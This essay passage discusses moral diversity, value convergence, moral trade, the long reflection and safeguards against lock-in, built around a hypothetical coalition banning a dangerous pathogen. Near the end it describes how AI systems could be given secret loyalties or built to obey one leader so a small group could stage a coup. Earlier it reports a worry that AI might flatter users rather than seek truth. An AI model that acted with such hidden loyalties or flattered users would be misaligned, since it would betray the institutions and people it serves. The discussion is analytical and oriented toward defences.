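Losing moral diversity is sometimes good, as the history of slavery shows. Athens, Rome, imperial China, the Islamic empires and the Aztecs had very different religions and governments, but they all permitted slavery. Today no country's law permits it, although people in many countries still suffer forced labour. The world's laws have become more alike in this respect, and hardly anyone would want to make slavery legal again in some countries to restore diversity.

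Dissenters played an important part in abolishing slavery. Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738 after he denounced members who owned slaves, but by 1776 they had forbidden members to own slaves. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981.

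Force also helped end slavery. The British navy seized slave ships, and the Union army defeated the Confederacy. So opponents of the coalition can't claim that convergence under pressure is always wrong.

Abolition nevertheless differed from a common ethic. Its supporters included evangelicals, admirers of the Enlightenment, economists who thought free labour more productive, and people who had escaped from slavery. They agreed on a rule against owning people without agreeing on religion or politics. The debate lasted decades, and slaveholders had every opportunity to reply. Enslaved people had lacked that opportunity, and abolition allowed more of them to speak, publish and eventually vote. It ended one kind of moral diversity but let millions more people disagree openly.

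The timing of lock-in matters even more. If a coalition in 1700 had permanently locked in the values that the world's cultures shared, those values would probably have included the right to own slaves. Agreement across many cultures would have looked like strong evidence that slavery was acceptable, but most of those cultures made the same mistake, and the people best placed to expose it had no say.

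*Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer takes the decline of slavery, torture and similar practices as a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. The post also concludes that people who are still improving are probably still doing something terrible. People who had lived both as slaves and as free citizens overwhelmingly preferred freedom, and many descendants of slaveholders came to agree with them. This is better evidence that abolition was progress than a society's approval of its own values, which a sceptic could discount because every society sees the steps that led to its values as progress.

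Mill expected some convergence. He thought people would dispute fewer truths as humanity improved, and he called this narrowing of opinion both "inevitable and indispensable". He considered it healthy if the settled opinions were true but dangerous if they were false. To keep settled truths from becoming empty formulas, he wanted teachers to find ways to present the opposing case, much as the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. For example, a school could teach the arguments slaveholders used without employing anyone who believes them.

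### Which kinds of diversity do the arguments protect?

None of these arguments for moral diversity requires letting a country legalize making the pathogen. Such a country would endanger people everywhere else, which Mill's harm principle forbids, and we don't need an experiment to learn that mass murder is bad. The arguments don't justify protecting a slaveholding state either, because its victims cannot leave or object.

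The arguments do support allowing differences in schooling, family law and government, where people can compare the results and move. They also support having independent scientists who can challenge the inspectors' account of how the pathogen spreads, since a factual error that everyone shares could make the ban useless or needlessly harsh. They most strongly support letting people who reject the public ethic live by another one, teach it to their children and try to change the law.

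How many separate traditions the world needs depends on the argument. Mill's case for dissent applies even to a single dissenter, and the example of systems A and B needs only two living alternatives. Hanson wants many more societies than now exist. Having many traditions is also not enough if they differ in things like cuisine but share one public ethic, because nobody would be left to question it. People who wear the same clothes and watch the same films could still seriously disagree about morality. The coalition's licensing rules and inspections would leave that disagreement largely intact, but its single curriculum would not.

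## Would values converge anyway if people had time to reflect?

Keeping several moral traditions alive is most useful if people can eventually find out which is right. If free reflection reliably led everyone to the same good values, the coalition's opponents would mainly have to keep reflection possible for long enough, and wouldn't need to worry much about which values people started with. But if people who reflect freely reach different values, the starting mix shapes the outcome even if nobody uses force.

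*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, considers how the likelihood of convergence should affect priorities. If the chance is about 50 per cent, the draft suggests, people should prevent extinction, collapse and lock-in, and leave the rest to later generations. If it is one in a billion, promoting particular values begins to look better. The likelihood of convergence also affects how bad extinction would be. If a pandemic killed everyone but spared other mammals, a second intelligent species might evolve, and if convergence is reliable, that species would reach the same values humanity would have reached.

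MacAskill's introduction to Forethought's *Better Futures* series gives rough numbers for the choice between preventing catastrophe and improving the future that follows survival. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and survivors can expect a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Perfecting the future after survival would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). If values converged so reliably that survivors could expect 90 per cent, removing the risk would add 18 per cent and perfecting the future would add 8 per cent. So the coalition's readiness to put safety first is easier to defend if values converge, provided that its measures leave people free to reflect.

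### Reasons to expect convergence

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, careful people might discover the same moral facts, much as mathematicians in different countries discover the same theorems. The draft's author favours a version in which people who have certain experiences learn from them that those experiences are good. People who tried enough kinds of experience and wanted to do right would then agree. The author adds that this theory is almost certainly wrong.

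Some philosophers expect agreement without relying on facts of that kind. According to notes in the draft, Michael Smith holds that claims about what people have reason to do are true only if fully rational people would come to want the same things, and he is somewhat confident that they would. David Sobel also ties value to what people would want under ideal conditions, but doubts that they would agree.

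Much moral disagreement may also come from ignorance. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia simply because they expect it to have different consequences. Better evidence would settle that dispute, and advanced AI might supply it and point out errors in reasoning.

Self-interest might also matter less as people get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100,000 ln *x* + *y*, where *x* is the dollars they spend on themselves and *y* the dollars they spend on others. They gain more from spending on themselves until *x* reaches $100,000, and after that they give away every further dollar. With $50,000 they give nothing, with $200,000 they give half, and with $100 million they give 99.9 per cent.

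Real billionaires do not behave like this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that they hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5 per cent return. The comparison slightly understates their generosity, because they reinvest much of the rest, and gifts may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. But some selfish desires have no natural limit. Someone might want to collect ever more galaxies, as others collect stamps, or might spend a fortune on a mistaken ideology.

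Patience could also favour altruists because people who care about future generations may save more, which would increase their share of the world's wealth. If they started with one-thousandth of all wealth and theirs grew 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of the total after about 350 years. However, patient people can have any values, and the important decisions might come much sooner.

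### WAM-convergence and the narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the world will reach "WAM-convergence", which is widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power would have to understand correctly what makes the future good and be significantly motivated by that understanding to pursue it. They would want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty, but would carry on unchanged after learning that another cause mattered more, does not have this motive.

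The question concerns "reasonably good conditions", in which nothing has already ruled out a very good future. Extinction or an early lock-in would rule it out, as would competition that drives history in a direction nobody chose, or a false idea so catchy that hardly anyone who hears it can give it up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of their drafts expected convergence even under a global dictatorship. On this view, a dictator with time and good advice would discover what is valuable and then bring it about. If the readers are right, the coalition could impose a flawed ethic and trust its successors to correct it.

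WAM-convergence is a demanding standard because, according to *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The paper calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A summary in Forethought's newsletter treats value as a product of many factors, such as how a society treats animals, whom it counts as a person and how it uses space. With ten factors, a society that scores 90 per cent on each achieves only 35 per cent of the possible value (0.9^10). One that scores perfectly on nine and 10 per cent on the last achieves 10 per cent.

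The target is narrow because the factors are multiplied. If the ten factors were added instead, the second society would achieve 91 per cent. Multiplication is plausible for some factors, since a huge population adds nothing good if its members' lives are not worth living. It is less plausible for others, because a world with no great art could still be a very good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures count as nearly the best under it, and "fussy" if not. A person who thinks that peace, health and freedom are nearly all that matters has an easygoing view and can accept much looser agreement.

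### Ending disease, and then what?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject two optimistic arguments about convergence, the first being that people with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. They reply that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want them for incompatible reasons, and the agreement may end when everyone has enough.

Imagine two groups that can spend $1 trillion a year on improving the world. One group thinks that only pleasure matters, and the other thinks that people should live freely chosen lives, including hard ones. Both want to end disease and extreme poverty first, which would cost, say, $2 trillion a year. At this stage they agree on how to spend every dollar, so an observer might conclude that they have the same values.

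Then new technology gives them $1,000 trillion a year. They still agree about the first $2 trillion, but that is now only 0.2 per cent of the money. The first group wants to spend the rest on vast numbers of computers that run simple, blissful minds. The second thinks this is an appalling waste and wants room for people to explore, quarrel and raise children. Neither group has changed its values, but until now they couldn't afford to do anything that would reveal the difference.

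The coalition could make the same mistake with its public ethic. Its member states might agree on every sentence because the ethic covers only present problems, and discover their disagreements once it has become binding.

### What agreement is evidence of

Moral progress is the basis of the second optimistic argument. Over the past few centuries many societies have given up slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, so perhaps some force is pushing people towards the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three other explanations:

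- Liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents, such as who won the Second World War and the Cold War.
- Industrial economies may reward liberal values, in which case the trend could stop once machines do the work.
- Trade and the fear of war may encourage countries to conform.

They also think people overrate the progress. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and they now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Slaves and women could protest, organise and persuade, but chickens cannot, and future engineers might design digital minds that never complain. So even if past progress was real, the process that produced it may not help animals or digital minds.

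Agreement is better evidence of truth if people reached it independently. Suppose ten societies consider whether some practice is wrong. Before they judge it, the practice is as likely to be wrong as not, and each society has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. If all ten reason separately and condemn the practice, the odds that it is wrong are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ten verdicts provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 60 per cent.

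Agreement that began under pressure is weak evidence, even if it later becomes sincere. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the American government pressed the church to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The government's campaign would explain their opinion whether or not polygamy is wrong. Likewise, Britain pressed many countries to abolish the slave trade, so the number of countries that abolished it overstates how many reached that conclusion for themselves.

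Societies can also reason separately and still share a bias, as the many cultures that permitted slavery did. If a common interest, such as profit from slave labour, lowers each society's chance of judging correctly to 40 per cent, a unanimous verdict from ten societies is 98 per cent likely to be wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when people had different interests and did not learn their opinions from one another. The Quakers who gave up their slaves acted against their financial interest, so their judgement is better evidence against slavery than that of a government that signed a treaty under threat from the British navy.

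If a billion people reflect with the help of one AI model and reach the same conclusion, much of their agreement may come from the model's training. Agreement among people who used differently trained models would be better evidence that reflection itself makes values converge, though MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that different models could also lead their users toward different conclusions.

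### Where long reflection might lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people agree today partly because they have reflected so little. They model reflection as a partly random walk through the space of moral views. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

The comparison depends on whether anything pulls people's views together. In the table, two people start with the same view, and each person's view then changes in random steps with a typical length of 1. In the last column, each step also closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to a correct answer, which is set to be their starting view.

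| Steps taken | Typical gap with no pull | Typical gap with a pull towards one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 10 |

Without a pull, the gap keeps growing in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Even a weak pull stops it from growing. If the two walkers are pulled towards different answers, they end up about as far apart as those answers.

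In their main argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether such a pull exists and whether people would follow it, both if moral realism is true and if it is false.

If moral realism is true, there is a correct answer that might attract people, but it could seem very strange to them. According to the unsigned draft, this is because human preferences depend on which animals developed higher intelligence. It was primates, but it might have been bees, lobsters or tigers, and it would be lucky if primates' preferences were close to the truth. People might reject the right ethic even if a wise adviser explained it, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

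Knowing the truth might not change what people do, either. Some philosophers think that a person who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel some motive to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning uncomfortable moral truths, as many avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Others think that a person can accept a moral claim without being moved by it, in which case the whole world might learn the right values and still not act on them.

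This part of the argument shows that realism does not guarantee convergence, but convergence could still be likely. People sometimes accept conclusions that cost them money, as the Quakers did. The correct ethic may also seem less alien if people approach it over many generations than if they hear it all at once.

If realism is false, there are no facts about value, independent of people's attitudes, for their views to converge on. On a common version of this view, what is good for the future, from a given person's perspective, is whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. But people disagree about what ideal reflection is. When a strong intuition conflicts with a simple principle, some people give up the intuition and others give up the principle. Some would accept any conclusion an argument led to, while others would stop if it implied that they should care no more for their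 children than for strangers. An objective standard for good reflection could settle these disputes, but someone who doubts that there are objective values has little reason to accept one.

People who agreed on a moral theory would still have many questions to settle. If two people both became classical utilitarians, they would want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, but they would also have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such choices "free parameters". If there were 20 of them, and two people had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20.

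Shared human nature should produce more agreement than chance would, and that might be enough for an easygoing view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is far too weak for a narrow target. Some readers told them that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's aims closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

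In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Much of the remaining optimism comes from the possibility that groups with different values will trade with one another. These figures are his personal judgement, and someone with an easygoing view could reasonably put the value much higher.

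### What readers objected

In the comments on a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader called OscarD objected that most people might never seek moral truth but could still learn from the few who do. Over many generations, the slow, steady influence of those few could change the views of a whole society. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD answered that if truth and popularity were unrelated, the truth-seekers would still exert some push in the right direction. That seems correct, but a small push might take too long to prevent someone from locking in a different view.

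The EA Forum featured the essays in April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*), and Moorhouse answered questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Rafael, a reader, objected to the essays' comparison of a near-best future with a small island that a ship is trying to reach. He wrote that, according to the essays themselves, the ship will probably miss the island. He would improve the ship, meaning the institutions and habits that carry society towards better regions, and settle for reaching somewhere very good.

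Moorhouse agreed that aiming only for the best could justify terrible gambles, such as giving one group all the power and hoping it chooses well. He did not think anyone should maximise the chance of a great future whatever the harm. He hoped that seeking a great future and making steady improvements would usually call for similar policies, since concentrated power looks bad for both. Rafael replied that the two can conflict, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal. The coalition's plan could create this conflict if a common curriculum made the next fifty years safer but left people less able to question it afterwards.

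Another reader thought that people's descendants might become so different that their future would be worth nothing on average. Moorhouse answered with four kinds of optimism in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he considered coherent, though less secure than they first appear. A person might:

- want whatever is truly valuable, and trust history to converge on it;
- want whatever they would value after ideal reflection, and expect history to imitate that reflection closely enough;
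- want only their own corner of the world to go well and the rest to avoid moral horrors;
- have wants that cost other groups little, and expect to satisfy them by trading.

Only the first two views depend on convergence. A monk who wants his monastery to survive in peace could hold the third and be content with a future in which most people never come to share his values.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI would help people reflect. One warned that AI systems might become better at persuading people than at finding moral truths, because they learn best from quick, clear feedback, which philosophy seldom provides. Another expected philosophy to advance faster than experimental science, because it needs only thought. Moorhouse saw no reason in principle why an AI could not reason morally, but he thought the worry that it might just tell people what they want to hear was "not a crazy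 thing". If the coalition's schools used AI that did this, pupils could spend years reflecting and end up more confident in the opinions they started with.

### A reason to seize power?

Doubts about convergence could encourage the lock-in that the coalition's opponents fear. People who expect everyone else to end up with the wrong values may conclude that they should take as much power as they can and make their own values permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this conclusion, mainly because most people start with so little power.

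Suppose that someone has a billionth of the world's power, nobody else will converge on their values, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. Becoming a hundred times more powerful would raise this only to about a millionth. In a world where many people would converge on the same values, the future is worth far more from the start, and a small improvement in everyone's prospects achieves more than that hundredfold gain in power. They should therefore act mainly as if they live in a world where people would converge.

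MacAskill and Moorhouse add in a note that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. A government in the coalition might control a tenth of the world's power and could hope to double it, so the arithmetic would give it no reason to hold back. Its ministers would need another reason to avoid locking in their values, such as the chance that those values are mistaken by standards they would accept after more thought.

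## Can a shared danger be met without shared values?

People who reflect freely may never agree about values, so the coalition needs a way to deal with the pathogen kit while they still disagree. It could seek agreement on a single rule, offer people with other values something in return for their cooperation, or make everyone safe first and leave the choice of values to later generations. None of these requires shared values, but each can fail.

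### One rule, many reasons

In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case but disagree about the theory that justifies it. They do this by giving narrow reasons and leaving out the deeper ones. Governments did much the same when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Three ministers could likewise sign a ban on the pathogen, one because killing is a sin, another because millions would die, and the third because she fears what a hostile neighbour would do with it.

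Their agreement may break down over a case none of them foresaw. Suppose a vaccine laboratory asks to make a small amount of the pathogen. The minister who counts deaths will allow it if the vaccine would probably save more people than an accident would kill. The religious minister may think it wrong to make the pathogen for any purpose, and the third would allow it in her own country but not in her neighbour's. Treaties often settle such disputes with a number, which ministers can bargain over without agreeing on what makes killing wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, lets each member hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes.

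The agreement may also fail if one party becomes much stronger. John Rawls, in "The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus" (1987), contrasted two kinds of settlement. In a *modus vivendi*, each side keeps the rule only because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Rawls's example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, and either would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each side has its own moral reasons for the rule and would keep it even if it became dominant.

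The religious minister would still support the ban after a shift in power, but the third minister might not, since she signed out of fear. The pathogen would also kill her own people, though, so she has a selfish reason to keep the ban however strong her country becomes. She would lose that reason if her scientists secretly developed a vaccine. A ban that rests on fear may therefore last for decades and then fail quickly, so inspectors should look for secret stocks of vaccine as well as for the pathogen.

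### What has to be the same everywhere

A ban needs uniformity in three places, and even there countries can differ in a good deal:

| Part of the ban | What has to be the same | What each country can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibited act | The list of organisms, equipment and quantities | Why the act is wrong, and what else to forbid |
| Inspection | The chance of finding a hidden laboratory | Who inspects, and how they enter a home or a temple |
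| Enforcement | Someone stops offenders before they finish | The courts, the procedure and the sentence |

Inspection allows the least variation between countries. If inspectors would find 90 per cent of hidden laboratories in each of 150 countries but only 10 per cent in one other, the average across all the countries would be 89 per cent. But a group that knew this would move to the country with weak inspections, where it would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice.

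The hard case is a country that refuses inspection because of its values. Its people might believe, for example, that outsiders must never enter a monastery. The country might condemn the pathogen as strongly as any other, but a monastery could hide a laboratory. The coalition could propose substitutes, such as inspectors who share the country's religion, waste water tests, or records of every delivery of laboratory supplies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision called managed access, which lets a country cover equipment or restrict entry to some rooms if it addresses the inspectors' concerns in another way.

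Offering substitutes also makes a refusal stronger evidence that a country is hiding something. Suppose that 5 per cent of countries are hiding a laboratory and refuse every kind of inspection, while 10 per cent of the honest ones refuse entry on principle. A country that refuses then has about a 34 per cent chance of hiding something (0.05 / 0.145). If the coalition offers substitutes that nine out of ten honest objectors accept, the chance rises to 84 per cent for a country that still refuses (0.05 / 0.0595).

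Some countries may object to any foreign knowledge of their affairs because they value independence itself. No substitute would satisfy them, so narrow agreement fails. The coalition must then accept the risk, cut such a country off from the supplies it would need for the technology, or force it to accept inspection. Forcing inspection would take the kind of power Bostrom calls for in his argument for global governance. It would override something the country sincerely values, but it would be a much smaller imposition than the single public ethic, since the country could keep its religion, schools and laws, and go on arguing that the inspections were wrong.

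A treaty without inspections is easier to agree on but protects people less. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

### Moral trade

A country that doesn't share the coalition's priorities might still cooperate in exchange for something it wants. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, without changing the other's mind.

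Even opponents can benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. Since the gifts would largely cancel out, they could both give to Oxfam instead. This can still make sense if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Rebecca would then think the two campaign gifts together do as much good as $500 for her side, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

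Such deals need two kinds of trust. The first, factual trust, is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria cannot watch every meal Paul eats, but they can check on each other every year and end the deal if either cheats. They could also deposit money that a cheat would forfeit. If cheating would gain someone $100 and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, a deposit of more than $1,000 removes the temptation. No deposit would deter a government that expected to win a war by using the pathogen, so deals between governments would still need inspectors.

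Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have given up meat next year anyway, and even he may not know whether he would have. Contracts cannot solve this problem, and Ord thinks long agreements make it worse, because people find it harder to say what they would otherwise be doing in ten years.

Both problems would arise if the coalition offered to restore the country's monasteries in return for testing their wastewater. Other countries might then claim sacred objections to get a similar offer. Ord describes the same incentive on a small scale, with someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He argues that such incentives would not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. That is a fair reply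 when people are free to stop, but a coalition afraid of a pandemic can't easily do so.

Moral trade can also harm outsiders. Ord points out that it guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who trade. Two governments might secure each other's support for the ban by each agreeing to ignore how the other treats its minorities.

### Compromise after AGI, and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, see much larger opportunities for trade after AGI. If most people would be content with a very good ordinary society, while a small group of total utilitarians wanted to create as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies people can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they might build a society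 whose members are both very happy and very wise. If they instead split the resources equally and didn't cooperate, each could achieve at most half of what it wants. If the combined society were 90 per cent as good as the ideal by both standards, each would achieve 90 per cent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less from trade when both sides want ever more of the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, even though the two worshippers' values look more alike. Trade also requires that someone with the right values take part, and if a few people have all the power, probably none of them will hold those values. A majority might also ban something that only a minority values, so nobody could buy permission for it.

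Threats can make bargaining harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a lot. Suppose a cruel farm is as bad for Bob as losing 10 units of resources, and Alice would have to use 1 unit either to open such a farm or to reform one she already has.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice already has a cruel farm, and Bob pays her 6 to reform it | +5 | +4 |
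| Alice has no farm, and Bob pays her 6 not to open one | +6 | −6 |
| Alice has no farm, Bob refuses to pay, and she opens one | −1 | −10 |

In the first two cases, Bob pays the same amount and gets the same result for animals. The first is a trade that helps them both, and the second is extortion, which leaves Bob worse off than if he had never met Alice. The cases differ only in what Alice would have done without him, which is what counterfactual trust concerns. Similarly, a country that asks for money before it admits inspectors may be selling something it values, or it may be inventing an objection to get paid.

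If Alice is committed to carrying out her threat, it is worth making whenever she thinks Bob has more than a one in seven chance of giving in. Bob can protect himself with a firm reputation for refusing threats. But if Alice misjudges his resolve and opens the farm, both lose.

Even rare threats could do great damage. Suppose future people spend 1 per cent of their resources carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent normally does good. The world then keeps only 49 per cent of its possible value (0.99 − 0.5). MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and so lose much of their property to people who will. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but the same technology might make threats unbreakable too, and they doubt that everyone would accept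 a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### Safety first, values later

The long reflection avoids bargaining over final values by postponing the choice. Ord divides humanity's future into three stages, in which people first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a very low level, then work out what is worth valuing, and only then try to achieve it. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes an encyclopaedia entry with estimates of how long the second stage should last, ranging from centuries, in Ord's book, to a million years, in an interview with MacAskill.

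In another interview, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasted a billion years, that would be the same share of its life as about seven hours of an 80-year human life. Meanwhile, people would do only what seems good on almost any moral view, such as ending poverty and improving their understanding of the world. MacAskill wants AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgements. He calls it reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. If the debate ends in disagreement, he suggests dividing the universe between the rival views, which would again involve moral trade.

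In an essay quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, Hanson argues that small local choices tend to move together and within a few decades add up to changes too expensive to reverse. No government decided, for example, that most of humanity should live in cities. Preventing all such changes for centuries, he objects, would take a far stronger and more intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He adds that people would grow used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

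Arithmetic supports his worry about vetoes. If the world contained 100 independent groups, each with a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to end the reflection, the chance that all would agree would be 0.6 per cent (0.95^100).

In the forum discussion, one participant admitted that the long reflection was "rather dystopian" but preferred it to extinction, or to a future in which competition eliminates everything people now value. Another pointed out that human life changed slowly for most of history, so people may tolerate a static society better than Hanson thinks. A third attributed the dispute to different values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by copies of human brains, which many readers find bleak. A participant who is apparently Hanson replied that this future contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer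 it to an endless reflection. He also doubted that rules made after a long reflection would improve later ages.

Comparing the reflection with extinction doesn't show that it is the best way to avoid extinction. The point about slow change is stronger, but peasant societies changed slowly because they were poor and knew little, while a technologically advanced world would have to keep willing inventors from inventing. Hanson's argument therefore seems right about any plan to stop every irreversible change, but it is much weaker against a plan to postpone only a few acts. Hanson allows that people might slow change in limited areas for limited times.

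MacAskill proposes something closer to this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. For example, governments could agree to delay settling other star systems, with the agreement taking effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. Enforcing it would mean monitoring rocket launches rather than whole populations. But languages would still die out and habits would still change, so this smaller version would preserve only some of the choices the long reflection was meant to keep open.

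Another proposal is to postpone the largest decisions in steps. *Why Viatopia is Important* discusses "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer towards something good. It describes a global constitutional convention that members extend whenever they find more to consider, so they don't have to decide at the start to wait for 10,000 years. This meets Hanson's worry about vetoes only if the convention ends by default and members must vote to extend it. If ending it required a unanimous vote, it could become the permanent regime he fears.

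Timing may be the most serious problem. One participant in the forum discussion observed that AI might transform the world within a century or two, long before a reflection lasting many centuries could reach a conclusion. The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, adds that leaving decisions to wise descendants helps only if wise descendants are in charge. Most of the suffering he fears comes from futures where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. So a promise to reflect later is worth little unless people also prevent anyone from taking control before then.

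### Keeping emergency powers temporary

The coalition could write an end date into its measures. Like Williams, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI makes change very fast, a law could instead expire after computers have done a fixed amount of computation. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's argument, in a letter to James Madison, that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

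An expiry date does little if the government can renew its powers with a bare majority. South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly for every extension of an emergency after the first. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004) that the required majority should rise with each renewal, up to 80 per cent. A government with 65 per cent of the seats could then renew its powers alone while the threshold was 60 per cent, but would need votes from other parties once it reached 70.

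A high threshold for renewal also lets a minority end a measure that people still need. At 80 per cent, just over a fifth of the members could block renewal or demand concessions for their votes. The ban on making the pathogen should therefore continue until the coalition repeals it, since attackers could otherwise wait for it to expire. The emergency powers, such as house searches without a warrant, should still end unless a large majority renews them. Countries should likewise be free to leave the common curriculum but not the ban, because leaving the ban would endanger everyone else.

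Legal safeguards such as supermajority rules and expiry dates can fail when a ruler can choose who votes. In March 1933 Hitler needed a two-thirds majority in the German parliament to let his cabinet make laws without it. The Nazis had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. The Enabling Act passed with a four-year limit, and a parliament without opposition members renewed it in 1937 and 1939.

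Each safeguard has a weakness of this kind:

| Safeguard | How a stronger ruler could defeat it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Control the renewal vote | Funds and equipment that stop working on the date |
| Supermajority | Exclude opponents from the vote | Voters in several countries |
| Right to leave | Close the border | Other countries willing to take people in |
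| Right to dissent | Arrest or censor critics | Communications that are hard to block |
| Outside review | Dismiss the reviewers or hide evidence | Foreign reviewers who collect their own evidence |
| Several centres of power | Take them over one at a time | Separate armies, AI suppliers and chip factories |

Most of the remedies in the last column depend on people the ruler doesn't control. Having several centres of power is therefore the safeguard most likely to survive after an actor gains power, and the other safeguards probably won't last long without it. The centres must also be strong enough to act before the ruler absorbs them. Otherwise a ruler who has held power only briefly might reach lock-in escape velocity.

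AI could weaken this safeguard too. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Developers might build AI systems to obey one leader rather than the institution, give them secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful ones for themselves. He suggests that armies buy AI from several companies, that more than one branch of government oversee it, and that developers train it to refuse to help with a coup. Chip production also depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which gives them some bargaining power with whoever leads in AI.

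Dividing power can leave more people able to start a disaster. The coalition can limit this danger by dividing the power to approve an act rather than the power to carry it out. Requiring three officers to consent on the B-59 made a launch less likely, whereas letting each of them fire alone would have made it more likely. Extraordinary powers, such as seizing a laboratory, could require approval from several countries, while each country could still expose abuses on its own.

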